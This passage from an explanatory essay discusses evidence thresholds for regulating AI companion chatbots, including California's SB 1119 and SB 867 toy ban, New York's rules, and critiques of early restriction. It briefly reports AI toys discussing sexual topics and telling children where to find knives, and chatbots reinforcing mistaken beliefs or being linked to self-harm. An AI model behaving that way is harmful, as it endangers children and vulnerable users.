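They also compare today's demands for evidence with the tobacco industry's. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". They point out that the 2024 article did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations. These are good reasons to check who is asking for more evidence, but they don't show that the request is wrong. A call for evidence is easier to trust when the people making it name the study that would settle the question, who will pay for it and when it will end.

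The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani and Casper are both in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.). Both positions allow for gathering evidence now while being more careful with restrictions. They differ mainly over how much a company should have to do while the evidence is missing.

### Minimum viable evidence

Orben and Matias begin with Molly Russell, who died by suicide in 2017 at age 14. A London inquest attributed her death to "depression and the negative effects of online content", while scientists were still debating whether and how digital technologies cause harm. The coroner had to reach a finding about one girl, but many scientists want causal evidence across a population before they will test a remedy.

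The proposed alternative is minimum viable evidence, the least evidence of harm that people agree is enough to start testing remedies. According to the University of Cambridge, panels could set this threshold. Their members might be people from affected communities, other members of the public, or experts assembled as a "science court" to make rapid assessments.

The threshold of evidence for a test can be much lower than for a ban because a test is less disruptive and easy to stop. In the earlier example, five families' reports of manic episodes would not justify removing memory from every chatbot, but they might justify switching it off for a random half of one product's adult users. That test would also help show whether memory was contributing to the episodes.

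Orben and Matias would lower the threshold further for a company that obstructs or fails to support independent research and is not open about its own safety tests. Withholding data would then lead to earlier tests of the company's product, whereas under a fixed threshold it can delay them.

Withholding data may also be evidence of harm. If companies withheld data for 80% of harmful products and 40% of harmless ones, learning that a company had withheld data would raise the chance that its product was harmful from, say, 20% to 33% (0.16 ÷ 0.48). If companies withheld data equally often in both cases, perhaps because of privacy law, learning this would not change the estimate, and the only argument for a lower threshold would be its effect on incentives.

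A small company with no research staff could look much like one that obstructs research. The panel should therefore define obstruction in advance, for instance as refusing a request that an independent privacy board has approved.

### Stating what safety evidence covers

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed that providers state what their safety evidence covers, including how long researchers followed users and what patterns of use they tested. For an imaginary companion chatbot, the statement might read:

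| Part of the statement | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outputs tested | 20,000 single replies, checked for dangerous advice |
| Pattern of use tested | Text chats of about ten minutes a day |
| People studied | 900 adults in the UK |
| Configuration | Memory off |
| Follow-up | Four weeks |
| Not covered | Under-18s, use with memory on, and use beyond four weeks |

If the company sells this chatbot to 16-year-olds with memory switched on, a regulator can use this statement to see on launch day that the evidence doesn't cover them. With an expiry label, readers would only know when to recheck the finding.

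Li and colleagues respond to the objection that long studies are expensive and could delay useful products. They argue that the evidence should match the role a company offers its product for, so a tool for one isolated task needs less evidence than an assistant that advises the same person every day. They don't ask for proof that a product is free of every long-term harm. They suggest testing reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops, but think more restrictive measures need stronger evidence of likely harm.

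Disclosure on its own may protect nobody, because a company could publish the table above, admit the gap in evidence and keep selling the chatbot. Disclosure would be more useful if a regulator tied consequences to it. For example, a company without evidence on how the chatbot's memory feature affects teenagers might have to keep it off for them until it had some. To protect the privacy of the users studied, Li and colleagues want the study design to include consent, limited data retention and secure access.

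### California's and New York's rules on companion chatbots

California has acted on companion chatbots without waiting for long studies of children. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) acknowledged that the full effects on children of replacing human connection with AI "are unknown", but it pointed to reports of addictive use and cases in which users had harmed or killed themselves.

On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes the default settings the law requires for under-18s: a limit of one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, no push notifications and, with some exceptions from age 16, no memory between conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Most of the requirements start on 1 July 2027.

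The law includes several forms of evaluation:

- A company must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot.
- By January 2028, and every two years after that, it must test with children and parents whether they can find and use the safety controls.
- An independent auditor must check the company by January 2029 or before the chatbot's public release, whichever is later, and then every two years. Substantial changes that increase the risk to children require another audit.

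An earlier, stricter draft from June, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), required both the audits and the tests of controls every year. It also required the Attorney General to give qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data. The official digest of the final law, in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), mentions no such access and states that audit reports submitted to the Attorney General are confidential.

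The audits check whether companies comply, so they could find that every company enforces the two-hour limit without showing whether it makes children less lonely. National Law Review lists no duty to follow the same children over time. The limit may also miss the cause of harm. Li and colleagues point out that shorter conversations would not fix every problem, such as a chatbot that repeatedly confirms a mistaken belief.

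Newsom signed a stricter measure, SB 867, the same day. Until 1 January 2031, it bans companies from making or selling toys that contain companion chatbots (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026). The ban covers toys for children under 16 (Mondaq, *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Children Now (2026), argues that children should not be "experimental subjects" for testing whether new products are safe.

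Some of the evidence behind the ban on AI toys concerns harms that appear quickly. *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, cites researchers who found that AI toys discussed sexually explicit topics and told children where to find knives. The long-term effects of growing up with these toys are unknown. The ban is partly meant to allow time to study them, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will.

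New York's law takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) reports that the law bars chatbots from flattering minors, suggesting a personal relationship with them, or using personal details they shared in an earlier session.

Because the two start dates differ, New York's teenagers should have chatbots with these restrictions from January to June 2027, while most of California's new rules will not yet apply. Researchers could survey teenagers in both states before January and again in June, then compare the changes. Six months is short for a slow harm, and the comparison would fail if companies applied New York's rules across the country or teenagers lied about their age. Still, the surveys would cost little compared with the laws, and researchers can't collect the first set of answers once New York's rules have started.

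### The case against early restriction

Opponents of early restriction argue that it can stop people from learning how to make a product safe. *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, argues that the toy ban only postpones the problem. It says that legislators will be no closer to a set of rules in 2031, and that the ban will restrict responsible Californian developers while foreign ones carry on. Reason Foundation would rather the state spent the four years developing safety standards with manufacturers.

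This argument's strongest point is that a ban doesn't produce evidence. Its prediction that lawmakers will learn nothing is weaker, because if foreign companies keep selling the toys elsewhere, as Reason Foundation expects, researchers can study the children who use them. California could also develop standards during the ban.

False alarms are another drawback. If a regulator takes the precaution in the worked example against ten products, each with a 20% chance of harm, about eight of the precautions will be unnecessary. The ten precautions would still cost 100 units a year and prevent 200 units of expected harm. But if the true chance of harm were 5%, they would prevent only 50 units for the same cost. The World Happiness Report (2026) warns that policies based on overstated evidence can cause unintended harm. Repeated false alarms may also lead the public to ignore later warnings. Regulators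 can reduce these problems by starting with cheap, reversible steps and keeping a public record of which warnings turned out to be right.

Restrictions can also remove benefits. In 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. In his veto message, published by the California Legislature, he called those interactions "abhorrent" but objected that the bill could effectively ban the technology for young people, who he said need to learn to use AI. According to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026), the industry group Tech:NYC made a similar complaint about New York's law and also criticised its vague language. A company unsure what counts as flattery might withdraw a homework helper to be safe.

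Regulators should restrict the feature that seems harmful and leave the rest of the product available. Adam's Law partly does this, since a teenager can still use a chatbot for two hours a day. Regulators should also measure the lost benefits as carefully as the harm. If a shy boy used a chatbot to practise conversations before trying them with classmates, taking it away could leave him lonelier.

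Rules can also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. A sunset clause, such as the 2031 date in the toy ban, ends a rule unless lawmakers renew it, while a review clause keeps the rule until lawmakers change it. If lawmakers are deadlocked, the choice of clause determines whether the rule continues. A sunset clause is safer if a needless rule would be worse than the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Otherwise, a review clause is safer. Either works better if a study will finish a few months before the expiry or review date.

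California has shown that it can revise rules quickly, but it hasn't shown that it waits for evidence before doing so. Its first companion-chatbot law took effect in January 2026, and a supporter quoted by Senator Steve Padilla's office looked forward to adapting the rules "as we learn more". That September, Adam's Law removed the first law's requirements for known minors, almost ten months before companies' first annual reports were due.

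Finally, politicians may set the threshold to suit their supporters. Companies can lobby them to set it so high that no study could meet it, or advocacy groups can push them to set it so low that any anecdote would. The toy ban passed California's Senate unanimously and its Assembly by 74 votes to 1, and few politicians would want to tell parents that later evidence had cleared the toys. Panels like those Orben and Matias suggest are also open to pressure, because someone has to choose their members.

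A public threshold makes pressure easier to see, though no procedure removes this problem. Before a study's results are known, the panel can publish its members' interests and what it will recommend after each possible result. In the worked example, it might commit to lifting the precaution if the year-long trial finds no harm. If it then kept the precaution anyway, it would have to explain what had changed.
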